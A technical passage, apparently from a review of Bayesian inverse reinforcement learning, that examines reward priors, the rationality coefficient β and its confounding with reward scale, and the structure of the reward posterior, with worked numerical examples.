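Both the Gaussian and Laplacian priors are proper, so both work with the softmax likelihood. If we read equation (3) of the 2007 paper literally, without the sum over actions, the Laplacian can give an improper posterior. For example, with 20 states, 10 observations, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, adding a large constant c to every reward adds 100c to the log-likelihood, while the Laplacian as printed subtracts only 10c. The posterior weight therefore grows without limit. The Gaussian avoids this because its penalty grows with c² and eventually exceeds the gain in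 log-likelihood.

### The Beta prior

In a planning problem, Ramachandran and Amir expect most states to have low or negative rewards and a few goal states to have high ones. They model this with

P(R(s) = r) = 1 / [ (r/Rmax)^(1/2) (1 − r/Rmax)^(1/2) ].

This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density on the range from 0 to Rmax, without its normalizing constant of 1/(πRmax). It has peaks at both ends, but it is symmetric, so high rewards are as common as low ones. The top and bottom tenths of the range each hold about 20% of the probability, so a world of 100 states would have about 20 goals on average. The prior also excludes the negative rewards that the description allows.

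An asymmetric Beta distribution matches the description much better. Beta(0.05, 0.5), whose density is proportional to (r/Rmax)^(−0.95) (1 − r/Rmax)^(−0.5), puts 84% of its mass in the bottom tenth of the range and 3% in the top tenth, so on average 84 of 100 states are worth almost nothing and three are goals. Stretching the range to [−Rmax, Rmax] would allow negative rewards.

Any Beta prior with peaks at both ends of its range has infinite density there. The posterior is still proper, but the MAP reward is not well defined, because a single state with a reward of exactly 0 makes the whole density infinite. A sampler on a grid containing 0 would never leave such a point once it arrived. Keeping the grid slightly inside the range avoids this.

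### The Ising prior and the adventure games

The priors so far treat states separately. Ramachandran and Amir also tried one that links neighbouring states, for adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A list of yes-or-no features describes each state, such as whether the agent has a key or a door is locked, along with the agent's position. States that differ in one feature are neighbours and often have similar rewards, since a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. The prior takes its form from the Ising model of magnetism, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way:

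P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)),

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs. J sets how strongly neighbours interact and H pushes all rewards up or down.

With a positive J, this formula lowers the probability when neighbours have rewards of the same sign, because the product of their rewards is positive. This is the opposite of the intended effect. If rewards are either 1 or −1 and H = 0, two neighbours with no other connections agree 12% of the time at J = 1 and 88% of the time at J = −1. Physicists usually write the model with the opposite sign, so this may be a slip or a different convention, and the paper gives no values for J or H.

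Even with a negative J, the product R(s)R(s′) is an imperfect measure of similarity. Two neighbouring states that both have a reward of 0.1 get almost none of the bonus that two states with rewards of 1 get. The prior therefore pushes rewards towards the extremes as well as towards each other, and it can be improper if the rewards are unbounded. Penalising (R(s) − R(s′))² would favour similarity directly. That prior would also need a term to fix the overall reward level, such as a weak Gaussian on each reward, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the differences unchanged.

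Ramachandran and Amir generated dungeon games with objects from a common-sense knowledge base and compared the Ising prior with the uniform and Gaussian priors. The rewards recovered with the Ising prior were significantly closer to the true ones. This result supports using knowledge about which states resemble each other, but the games had the structure that the prior was designed for. The published comparison also covers only the error in the rewards, not the quality of the resulting policies.

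### Priors on feature weights

A second way to connect states is to describe them by features. Abbeel and Ng assume a linear reward, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s), with known features φ_i and unknown weights w_i. The prior then covers d weights instead of N rewards. In one of Choi and Kim's tests, a grid of 576 cells is divided into 36 square regions with one weight each, so 36 numbers determine all the rewards.

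A prior on the weights implies a prior on the rewards. If the weights are independent Gaussians with variance σ², the covariance between the rewards of two states is σ² Σ_i φ_i(s)φ_i(s′). States with similar features therefore get similar rewards, which was also the aim of the Ising prior. Outside knowledge is also easy to express as a prior on the weights. For a simulated car race with 3,150 states, Choi and Kim use five weights, with a Gaussian prior centred on 1 for reaching the goal and on 0 for everything else.

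A prior over feature-based reward functions gives zero probability to any reward function that the features can't express. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. A robot whose features measure only distances to the other items could not represent a preference for the centre, and further demonstrations would not help.

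Brown and Niekum also require that |w₁| + … + |w_d| = 1. They want to bound how much worse a policy performs than the optimal one under the demonstrator's reward. Multiplying the weights by a positive number scales this loss without changing the optimal policy, so the bound would be meaningless without a fixed scale. They point out that the constraint excludes only the all-zero reward, since we can rescale any other to satisfy it. Under the softmax, though, rescaling the reward changes the predicted choices unless we divide β by the same factor.

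Their prior is uniform over the surface that the constraint defines. To draw from it, they sample each weight independently from a Laplacian distribution, then divide the weights by the sum of their absolute values. For example, draws of 1.61 and −0.51 give weights of 0.76 and −0.24. Normalised draws are uniform over the surface because the joint density of the original draws depends only on that sum. The surface has a finite area, so the prior is proper.

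As the number of features grows, a uniform prior over normalised weights puts more of its probability on demonstrators who care a little about many features. With 4 features, there is an even chance that one weight accounts for more than half the total. With 48, the number that Brown and colleagues use in their grid experiments, the chance is about 3 in 10 trillion. Their simulated demonstrators had random weights with the same normalisation, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for a demonstrator who cares about only one feature.

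### Priors shared across demonstrators and tasks

When several people demonstrate a task, a hierarchical prior is a compromise between assuming that they all have the same reward function and analysing each of them separately. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give each task or demonstrator its own reward function, drawn from a common prior that is itself unknown. A hyperprior, a distribution over possible priors, describes the uncertainty about this common prior.

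Suppose that, in a small version of stop-or-go, each demonstrator has x = 1 or x = −1, and β = 2. The population is equally likely to be keen, with 90% of people at x = 1, or averse, with 90% at x = −1. Three people each choose "go" once, which raises the probability of a keen population from 50% to 98.6%. After these choices, a fourth person has an 89% probability of x = 1 before making a choice. If that person stops once, the probability falls to 52%. Analyzing the fourth person alone with even prior odds would give 12%, and pooling all four choices as if they came from one person would give 98%.

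Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the approach on random decision processes with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration for each. Their hierarchical sampler lost less value than a version that assumed one common reward. As the number of tasks grew, its advantage increased and the common-reward version slowly got worse. They drew the tasks' rewards from a hierarchical model of the same kind, so the tests show how much the prior helps when its assumptions hold.

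They also replaced the product-Beta prior of their earlier work with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all states. This rules out adding a constant to every reward or rescaling the rewards, but not doing both together. The prior therefore separates the reward from β only partly, although they say it does so clearly. Multiplying the rewards by a fraction f and then adding (1 − f)/N to the reward of each of the N states gives another reward that sums to 1. All gaps between action values are then multiplied by f, so a coefficient of β/f gives exactly the same choice probabilities.

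Their second model removes the softmax, which they call "rather awkward and hard to justify". It starts with a posterior over policies given the recorded actions. For each policy, it finds the reward functions under which the policy's value is within ε of optimal in every state, and spreads probability over this set according to a base measure. It then averages over policies and over a prior on ε, which encodes how close to optimal we expect the demonstrator to be. On a five-state chain task with plenty of data, this model consistently outperformed an imitator, while simple Monte Carlo sampling of the softmax model converged slowly. The model still needs a base measure over rewards, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so belongs to every set.

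*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes methods for when we don't know how many kinds of demonstrator there are. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of reward functions grow with the data. Each trajectory either joins an existing group, with probability proportional to the group's size times the likelihood of the trajectory under the group's reward function, or starts a new group. A concentration parameter controls the probability of starting a new group.

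Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, tested such a prior, drawing each group's feature weights from a Gaussian. With 20 short trajectories from two types of simulated expert, the sampler recovered the two groups perfectly after 500 sweeps, though a run with the same settings had found three groups after 300. They used a concentration of 5, which gives a prior expectation of between eight and nine groups among 20 trajectories, so the two-group result came mostly from the data. With three types of expert, the sampler found the right number of groups but often assigned trajectories to the wrong one, because the types behaved too similarly in that environment.

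### Priors as regularisers

Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the search for the MAP reward into a familiar kind of optimisation:

log P(R | D) = log P(D | R) + log P(R) − log P(D).

The last term does not depend on R, so the MAP reward maximises the log-likelihood plus the log prior. With independent rewards, a Gaussian prior subtracts Σ R(s)²/2σ² (L2 regularisation) and a Laplacian prior subtracts Σ |R(s)|/b (L1 regularisation). A uniform prior adds no penalty inside its bounds.

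Choi and Kim show in their Theorem 1 that earlier IRL algorithms can be written as MAP estimates. They replace the softmax with a general likelihood proportional to exp(β f(D; R)), where f scores how well the reward function R fits the demonstrations D. Each algorithm corresponds to a particular choice of f and prior.

| Earlier algorithm | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled trajectories | Estimated value of the demonstrations under R, minus the optimal value under R | Uniform |
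| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same score, to the power 1 or 2 | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | Smallest margin, over all features, by which R's optimal policy beats the demonstrator | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference between R's smoothed policy and the observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy IRL | Log probability of the record under the trajectory model | Uniform |

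The table is useful for comparing the algorithms' assumptions, but it does not show that they are all valid Bayesian methods. A likelihood must sum to 1 over all possible records, and the constant that ensures this generally depends on R. The maximum entropy row meets this condition at β = 1 because its score is already a log probability. The other scores are not log probabilities, so exp(β f) lacks the normalizing constant, as the softmax does without its sum.

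The score in the first two rows also has a trivial solution. If R is zero everywhere, both values are zero and so is the score. No policy can beat the optimal one, so the score is positive only through chance in the sample, and the zero reward otherwise ties for the best fit. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, it is also the most probable reward before seeing any data, so it is the MAP estimate. Maximum margin planning normally prevents this with a loss function that requires a margin over other policies, but this version leaves it out. When the power is 2, the score also needs a minus sign, or worse fits would score higher.

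### Is Ng and Russell's algorithm a MAP estimate?

Ramachandran and Amir claimed in 2007 (Theorem 2) that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under equation (3) and a Laplacian prior. They give no proof in the paper. The claim concerns the version of the algorithm that takes a complete policy as input, so it doesn't conflict with the uniform prior in Choi and Kim's table.

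Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe that algorithm as maximising the gap in value between the best and second-best action. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a variant that sums the gaps between the best action and each of the others, with the bound |R(s)| ≤ Rmax and a penalty of λ Σ |R(s)|. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Subtracting this penalty is the same as adding the logarithm of a Laplacian prior, up to a constant, so this half of the theorem is right.

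The other half fails in stop-or-go. For a demonstrator who always goes, the linear programme maximises x − λx between 0 and Rmax. It returns Rmax if λ is below 1 and 0 if λ is above 1. The softmax posterior after k "go" choices has its peak at

x = ln(kβb − 1)/β

if kβb is greater than 2, and at 0 otherwise. With β = 2 and b = 1, the MAP reward is 0.80 after 3 choices and 2.04 after 30. The linear programme gains as much from widening a large gap as a small one, whereas the softmax log-likelihood levels off once the demonstrator's choice is nearly certain. With β = 100 and 3 choices, the MAP reward is only 0.06. So as the demonstrator approaches the perfect optimiser that the theorem assumes, the MAP reward shrinks towards zero, while the linear programme can still return Rmax.

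At the other extreme, where β times every gap is small and the demonstrator chooses almost at random, the two methods are approximately equivalent. The softmax log-likelihood of an action is then approximately a constant plus β times the difference between that action's value and the average value of all the actions. This difference is linear in the gaps and proportional to the sum in the Brown University slides.

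The theorem still fails if equation (3) is read without the softmax sum. The log-likelihood is then linear in Q*, as the linear programme requires, and in stop-or-go the two objectives agree because stopping is worth zero. But suppose that 20 states each appear once in the record, with β = 1, γ = 0.9 and b = 1. A constant reward c > 0 in every state adds 200c to the log-likelihood and subtracts only 20c from the log-prior, so under the literal formula the posterior increases as every reward is raised, up to the bound. In the linear programme, a constant reward adds nothing to the objective and incurs the penalty.

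Choi and Kim's general form allows an exact equivalence if the score f is the sum of the gaps and the prior is a Laplacian restricted to rewards that lie within the bounds and make the observed policy optimal. But this choice of f does not give the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, in either the printed or the corrected form.

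## The rationality coefficient

In the posterior, β controls how far each recorded choice moves the observer away from the prior.

### From no evidence to hard inequalities

At β = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random, so its choices are equally likely under every reward function. The posterior then equals the prior, however many choices the observer records.

As β grows without bound, the likelihood of a choice approaches 1 if the action is the only best one, 1/m if m actions tie for best, and 0 if some other action is better. Leaving ties aside, the posterior becomes the prior cut down to the reward functions that satisfy

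Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,b) for every recorded pair (s,a) and every alternative b.

These inequalities are Ng and Russell's conditions for the recorded states, written with action values. Each inequality either holds or fails, so seeing the same choice again in the same state adds no information, and the record doesn't show how much better the chosen action was.

### What a demonstrator's mistakes reveal

Suppose the demonstrator in stop-or-go chooses "go" 9 times out of 12. The likelihood is highest where P(go) = 3/4, which means odds of 3 to 1, so

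βx = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

If the demonstrator goes 12 times out of 12, the likelihood has no peak. It rises from 0.03 at βx = 1.10 to 0.92 at βx = 5 and almost exactly 1 at βx = 10. These choices rule out negative and very small values of x, but they hardly distinguish βx = 5 from βx = 10. The first estimate is finite because the demonstrator made three mistakes. It is still rough, with a standard error of about 0.67 from only 12 choices. With 900 "go" choices out of 1,200, the standard error would fall to 0.07.

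If β is known, the standard error of x after n choices is approximately 1/(β√(np(1 − p))), where p is the probability of going. For a given x, this error is smallest when βx is about 2.4, so a demonstrator who chooses the better action 92% of the time conveys the most about the size of the reward. After 100 choices, the error is 15% of x for this demonstrator, 41% for a noisier one with βx = 0.5, and 148% for a nearly perfect one with βx = 10.

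Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a Boltzmann demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one. In their extreme example, one action has reward 0 and the other has reward θ, a whole number from 1 to some limit. A perfect demonstrator takes the second action for every θ, so its policy contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so an observer who knows the whole policy and β can identify θ exactly.

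The result is about policies, and an observer can learn far less from a finite record of choices. With β = 1, a demonstrator errs about 7 times in 1,000 if θ = 5 and 2.5 times in 1,000 if θ = 6. If θ is 5, the observer needs about 1,200 choices, on average, to favour it over 6 by 20 to 1.

Chan and colleagues also tested the effect on short records. They generated 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99, in which three states each had a reward with four possible values, giving 64 reward functions. For each one they simulated a perfect planner and several kinds of irrational planner. They then computed the exact posterior from up to 30 recorded choices, always assuming the correct kind of planner, and measured the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function). With enough data, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion had a setting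 that gave a lower log loss than the perfect planner. For the Boltzmann planner, which is the self-consistent version, the best setting was β = 10.

The effect doesn't require randomness. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible weights on speed, a driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, and the observer gained 0.004 nats out of a possible ln 4, or 1.39. A driver that planned only three steps ahead behaved worse, but its behaviour varied more with the reward because it would leave the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough, and the observer gained 0.70 nats.

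This advantage is specific to reward learning. An apprentice who will face exactly the same choice does better with the perfect demonstrator, who reveals the right action in a single choice. The size of the reward matters when the environment changes, and Chan and colleagues construct changed environments in which the best action depends on whether θ exceeds a given threshold.

### β and the scale of the rewards

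The estimate above is for the product βx, and no amount of data can split it into β and x. To prove this for any MDP, multiply the Bellman equation by a positive β:

βQ*(s,a) = βR(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_a′ βQ*(s′,a′).

A positive factor can move inside the maximum because it does not change which action is best. The result is the Bellman equation for the reward function βR, with βQ* in the place of the action values. That equation has only one solution, so

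βQ*(s,a; R) = Q*(s,a; βR).

The softmax depends on β and R only through βQ*(s, a; R), which equals Q*(s, a; βR), so P(D | R, β) = P(D | βR, 1) for every possible record D. The demonstrations therefore can't separate β from the scale of R. Replacing Q* with the soft-optimal or self-consistent values doesn't change this, because their equations scale in the same way.

A model with β = 4 and rewards uniform on [−1, 1] is therefore the same as one with β = 2 and rewards uniform on [−2, 2]. Doubling any reward function in the first model gives one in the second with the same prior probability and the same predictions. In stop-or-go, if 9 of 12 choices are "go", the estimate of x is 0.55 for β = 2 and 0.27 for β = 4. Only the prior's scale distinguishes the two cases. Chan and colleagues illustrate the effect of reward scale in a small grid, where raising both rewards from 1 to 4 with β fixed at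 100 brings the demonstrator closer to perfect behaviour.

Fixing the scale of the reward gives β a definite meaning, but β then reflects both how reliably the demonstrator chooses and how much they care about the outcome. If every reward function must have unit length, a careful person who cares little about the outcome can have the same β as a careless person who cares a great deal. An indifferent demonstrator can be represented only by a β near 0, because the normalisation excludes the all-zero reward. In processes that never end, fixing the scale may still not determine β completely, for the reason described for the Dirichlet prior.

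### The same β at different discount factors

Action values add up future rewards, so the gaps between them depend on γ. Ramachandran and Amir use the bound |Q*| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ), which is 10 Rmax at γ = 0.9 and 100 Rmax at γ = 0.99.

How reliably a demonstrator with a given β picks the better action depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose one road leads to a state with reward 1 at every step forever, and another leads to a state with reward 0.9. The values of the two choices differ by 0.1γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the better road 71% of the time when γ = 0.9 and 99.995% of the time when γ = 0.99.

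Multiplying β by 1 − γ does not make it comparable across all problems, because some mistakes have no lasting consequences. Suppose a mistake lowers the immediate reward by 1 and changes nothing afterwards. The gap in value is then 1 at every γ, and with β = 1 the demonstrator avoids the mistake 73% of the time. If we cut β to 0.1 at γ = 0.99 to keep the two roads comparable, the demonstrator avoids this mistake only 52% of the time. For the same reason, comparing β across papers is unreliable unless the reward scales, discount factors and environments also match.

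### Choosing β by hand

Researchers usually fix β in advance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often omits the coefficient, which amounts to β = 1, or sets it to a single heuristic value. Ramachandran and Amir note in a footnote that the probabilities of the evidence should also be conditioned on β, but for simplicity they treat it as "just a parameter". Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) still use the softmax over Q* with one β for the whole record in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

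A hand-picked value of β is easier to defend if the analyst starts from a specific mistake. For example, if the demonstrator should choose the better of two options nine times out of ten when the worse one loses 0.5 in value, then β = ln 9/0.5, or about 4.4. This makes the reward scale explicit, and the analyst can check the nine-in-ten rate against people's performance on similar tasks.

### Estimating β from tasks with known rewards

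Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a separate calibration phase. They give a person a known reward function, ask them to act on it, and choose the β that makes their behaviour most likely. Because the reward is known, including its scale, β is the only unknown.

In stop-or-go, we could tell the demonstrator that the reward for going is exactly 1. If it then goes 11 times out of 12, the estimate is β = ln 11, or 2.40. With this β, the earlier record of 9 out of 12 for the unknown reward gives x = 1.10/2.40 = 0.46. If the demonstrator had gone all 12 times in this calibration, the estimate of β would have been infinite, so the calibration tasks need to be hard enough to produce some mistakes.

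Ghosal and colleagues estimated the β of simulated demonstrators with a mean error of about 0.05, using four calibration rewards and five pieces of feedback for each. The procedure relies on the person fully adopting the assigned reward function, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult to arrange. It also relies on β being the same in the calibration and in the real task, where the stakes or the controls may differ.

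In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) use tasks with known rewards to estimate the whole likelihood. They score a choice under a candidate reward function by how often experts made similar choices under similar known rewards. This method needs no β or softmax, but it requires many past tasks with recorded rewards. One suggested source is clinicians' notes, which often state the goal of a treatment.

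### Inferring β and the reward together

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis infer β jointly with the reward, using a Gamma(1,1) prior on β, an exponential distribution with mean 1. At every step, their Metropolis-Hastings sampler draws a new reward function and a new β from the priors, solves for Q*, and accepts or rejects the pair. They ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 2,000. A second sampler also infers the sequence of rewards that the agent received, but its policies outperformed the demonstrator's less consistently.

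The proposals are drawn from the prior, so the prior cancels from the acceptance ratio and only the likelihoods should remain. The paper's general rule gives this ratio, but its printed algorithm also divides the likelihood by the prior density. A sampler that followed the printed algorithm would behave as if the prior were flat over positive β. If the demonstrator made no mistakes, the resulting posterior can be improper, because the likelihood does not fall as β grows. The paper does not show which version produced its results.

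Inferring x and β jointly cannot remove the confounding. Suppose x is either 0.5 or 1, β is either 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely at first. After 9 "go" choices out of 12, the pairs (x = 0.5, β = 2) and (x = 1, β = 1) each have a probability of 32%, and they remain equally likely however many more choices are recorded. The probability that x = 1 is 47%, compared with 61% for an observer who was sure that β = 1 and 32% for one who was sure that β = 2. The joint result is less decisive because it includes uncertainty about β, which the other two ignore.

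Averaging over β mainly protects against overconfidence. For the demonstrator who stops ten times out of habit, averaging over the Gamma(1,1) prior reduces the factor in favour of the wrong reward from about 485 million, with β fixed at 2, to about 720, because the observer can now explain the stops as the behaviour of someone who chooses almost at random. The protection is only partial, since each further "stop" still nearly doubles the odds for the wrong reward, compared with multiplying them by 7.4 when β is fixed.

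When there are several demonstrators, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give each one its own β, drawn from a Gamma distribution whose parameters are also unknown. Observing reliable demonstrators therefore raises the expected reliability of a new one. Neither paper compares a sampler that infers β with an otherwise identical one that fixes it, so the experiments don't show how much inferring β contributes to the results.

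### What a wrong β costs

Consider one choice in stop-or-go by a demonstrator with β = 1, where x is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The observer assumes some other value of β. We can calculate the average log loss of its posterior:

| Assumed β | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 (correct) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.35 | 2.69 |

At β = 0 the observer ignores the choice and keeps the prior. Underestimating β wastes some of the evidence but is never worse than keeping the prior. Overestimating β by a factor of more than about 2.2 is worse, because the demonstrator makes the wrong choice 27% of the time, and when it does the observer becomes nearly certain of the wrong reward.

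Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a larger simulation. Their environment was a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colours and occasional random slips in movement. The rewards for the four colours formed a unit vector. After calibration, the observer received five demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. It then computed the posterior over 1,000 candidate reward functions and found the best policy for the posterior mean. The policy was evaluated by its regret, scaled so that the ideal policy scores 0 and a random policy scores 1. For very noisy demonstrators, assuming β = 1 gave clearly higher regret than using the fitted β, which did about as well as the true one. When demonstrators were more reliable than β = 1, assuming β = 1 hardly worsened the policy, though it did increase the error in the inferred rewards. The demonstration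 model in these tests used soft-optimal values instead of Q*.

Their explanation is partly right. If the demonstrator makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × the loss from that choice), so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. But their proposition that, for an optimal demonstrator, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β the observer assumes is false, and its proof leaves out the softmax denominator. For example, if x = 0.3 and rewards cannot exceed 1, a run of "go" choices is most likely under x = 1. A weaker claim is enough to explain the asymmetry. The best action always has at least an average share of the probability, so a correct choice can never count heavily against the true reward, however low the assumed β.

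Which error is worse also depends on the prior, because a wrong β is equivalent to a prior on the wrong scale. If the true value is β and the observer assumes β′, then P(D | R, β′) = P(D | (β′/β)R, β). An observer who overestimates β tenfold therefore infers the same rewards, up to scale, as one who knows β but has a prior ten times too wide.

The table shows the posterior under two priors, given unlimited data from a demonstrator with β = 1 on two separate stop-or-go tasks with x = 0.6 and y = 0.8.

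| Prior on the rewards | Assumed β = 0.1 | Assumed β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit length (x² + y² = 1) | (0.61, 0.79) | (0.07, 1.00) |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] for each | (1, 1) | (0.06, 0.08) |

Under the unit-length prior, the kind Ghosal and colleagues used, underestimating β leaves the ratio of the two rewards almost intact. If β is overestimated, the observer cannot shrink the rewards to explain frequent mistakes, so the best fit gives one of the tasks almost no reward. Under the uniform prior the rewards can shrink, so overestimation gives small rewards in the right ratio. Underestimation would need rewards of 6 and 8, but the bounds cap both at 1, which erases the difference between them. Overestimation is therefore the greater danger when the record is short and noisy, or when the prior fixes the size of the rewards. With plenty of data and a bounded prior, underestimation can be worse.

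Real demonstrators also make systematic errors, and fitting β helps with some biases but not others. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalued the future and paid attention mainly to the most intense moments. Regret was 0.37 ± 0.12 with β = 1 and 0.11 ± 0.08 with the fitted β, close to the 0.05 ± 0.10 of an observer with the true model of the bias. For simulated people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes, fitting made no difference. The best β for that bias varied widely between reward functions, so a value estimated in calibration did not carry over.

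Chan and colleagues, who fixed β at 10, were more pessimistic. They found that when the simulated demonstrator had some other bias, assuming Boltzmann noise could be worse than keeping the prior. In one case, a short-sighted demonstrator walked to a small nearby reward because the larger one lay beyond its planning horizon, and the observer inferred that the two were worth nearly the same. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. The study did not fit β, so its results do not show how much of the harm came from a high β and how much from the softmax itself.

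Evidence from real people is limited. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven participants for five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. They estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. For demonstrations, the fitted value performed better than β = 1. For comparisons, it made little difference because participants answered almost perfectly.

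The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, since β also affects which kind looks most useful. A demonstration is a choice among many behaviours, and a very noisy person will often pick one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison offers only two options, and the learner can select an informative pair. In the simulations, demonstrations carried more information at high β and comparisons at low β, even when the person was equally reliable at both. A learner that assumes too high a β for demonstrations will therefore keep requesting them when it would learn more from a comparison.

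## The shape of the reward posterior

The posterior density that a sampler has to explore has one dimension for every unknown reward. With 20 states and four actions per state, it has 80 dimensions if each state-action pair has its own reward. The difficulty depends on whether the density has one peak or several, and on how far it extends in directions where the demonstrations give no information. Both depend on how Q* varies with the reward.

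### Reward optimality regions

For a fixed policy, every value is linear in the rewards. Q*(s,a) is the maximum of such linear functions, one for each policy the agent could follow after taking a, so it is convex and piecewise linear in the rewards.

Suppose a demonstrator can take a sure payment of 1 or open a door and keep one of two prizes, worth r₁ and r₂. Ignoring discounting, Q*(door) = max(r₁, r₂). This is 1 if the prizes are worth (1, 0) or (0, 1), but only ½ at the midpoint (½, ½). In general, the Q* of the average of two reward functions is never higher than the average of their Q* values, because the agent can use a different policy for each reward function but only one for their average.

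Choi and Kim prove that V* and Q* are convex (their Theorem 2) and differentiable almost everywhere (Theorem 3). The exceptions occur where two policies tie for best, which in the door example is the line r₁ = r₂. Q* is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly because the slope is the optimal policy's expected discounted number of visits to each state and action, and the optimal policy changes at the line.

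They call the set of reward functions that make a policy π optimal its reward optimality region. It consists of the rewards that satisfy

R(s,a) ≤ V^π(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V^π(s′) for every s and a,

which are Ng and Russell's conditions, extended to rewards that depend on actions. With 20 states and 4 actions there are 80 inequalities, but the 20 for the policy's own actions always hold with equality, which leaves 60. Each region is a cone with flat sides, and it contains every average of its members.

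The regions fill the whole space, because every reward function has an optimal policy, and they overlap only where policies tie. When rewards depend on actions, there are as many regions as deterministic policies, about a trillion in this case. A reward of 1 for the actions a policy takes and 0 for all others lies inside that policy's region. When rewards depend only on the state, some regions can coincide. For example, two actions with the same transitions always tie, so policies that differ only in choosing between them share a region.

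### One peak or several

The log-likelihood of k recorded choices is

log P(D | R) = Σ_i β Q*(s_i,a_i) − Σ_i log Σ_b exp(β Q*(s_i,b)).

Both sums are convex in R, so the log-likelihood is a difference of convex functions. This alone barely constrains its shape, since we can write any smooth function in that form.

Within a single region, Q* is linear in R, and the softmax log-likelihood is concave in the action values, so it is concave in R. The logarithms of the uniform, Gaussian and Laplacian priors are concave too. Under these priors, each region therefore has at most one peak (possibly flat-topped), and the posterior cannot have more separate peaks than there are policies. Neither limit is guaranteed under the Beta priors with peaks at both ends.

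The door example shows how several peaks arise. Suppose the observer knows that the sure payment is worth 1 and sees the demonstrator open the door three times, but never sees which prize it keeps. With β = 2 and a standard normal prior on the value of each prize, the posterior has one peak at (1.53, 0) and another at (0, 1.53). Any path between them crosses the line r₁ = r₂, where the density is at most 40% of its height at the peaks. After 30 openings the peaks are at (2.56, 0) and (0, 2.56), and the density on the line is at most 6% of the peak height. The valley deepens because each opening is further evidence that at least one prize is valuable, but not of which one. Seeing the demonstrator keep the first prize even once would help distinguish the original peaks, since that choice is over 20 times as likely at (1.53, 0) as at (0, 1.53).

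Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior as "typically multimodal", but they do not show this. In their four-state example, three kinds of reward explain one policy. But if each makes the observed policy optimal, all three lie in the same region, along with every mixture of them, and the posterior has no dip between them under a uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian prior. A near-perfect demonstrator with a record in every state also produces no separate peaks under these priors, because the posterior is the prior restricted to one region. Separate peaks come mainly from gaps in the record, such as the missing choice of prize.

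### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose we know β and have seen so many choices in every state that we know every choice probability exactly. Under the softmax,

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = β [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)].

The probabilities therefore fix the differences between action values within each state, and nothing else. Let A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) be the gap between an action and the best one, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. We can calculate it from the probabilities. The Bellman equation then gives

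R(s,a) = A*(s,a) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V(s′),

and every function V of the state, not just the true one, gives a reward that fits. To check this, substitute the reward into the Bellman equation. Since the best action in each state has A* = 0, the action values A*(s,a) + V(s) satisfy the equation, and it has only one solution. The predicted choices depend only on A*, so they are the same for every V. With 20 states and 4 actions, the data fix 60 of the 80 unknowns and leave one free number per state.

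For example, a demonstrator acts forever in a world with two rooms, A and B, and can press "stay" or "move" in each. With γ = 0.9 and β = 2, it presses "move" 88% of the time in A and "stay" 88% of the time in B. In each room, the button it presses less often is then worth 1 less than the other. The table gives three reward functions that predict exactly this behaviour.

| | Button reward | Room reward | Gaussian compromise |
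|---|---|---|---|
| "Move" in A | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| "Stay" in A | −1 | 0 | −0.52 |
| "Stay" in B | 0 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| "Move" in B | −1 | 1.11 | −0.03 |
| Value of A | 0 | 10 | 4.75 |
| Value of B | 0 | 11.11 | 5.25 |

The button reward depends only on which button the demonstrator presses and is higher for the right one. Under the room reward, the demonstrator earns 1.11 for every step it spends in B, whichever button it presses. The Gaussian compromise is the most probable reward function, among all those that fit, under an independent Gaussian prior centred on zero.

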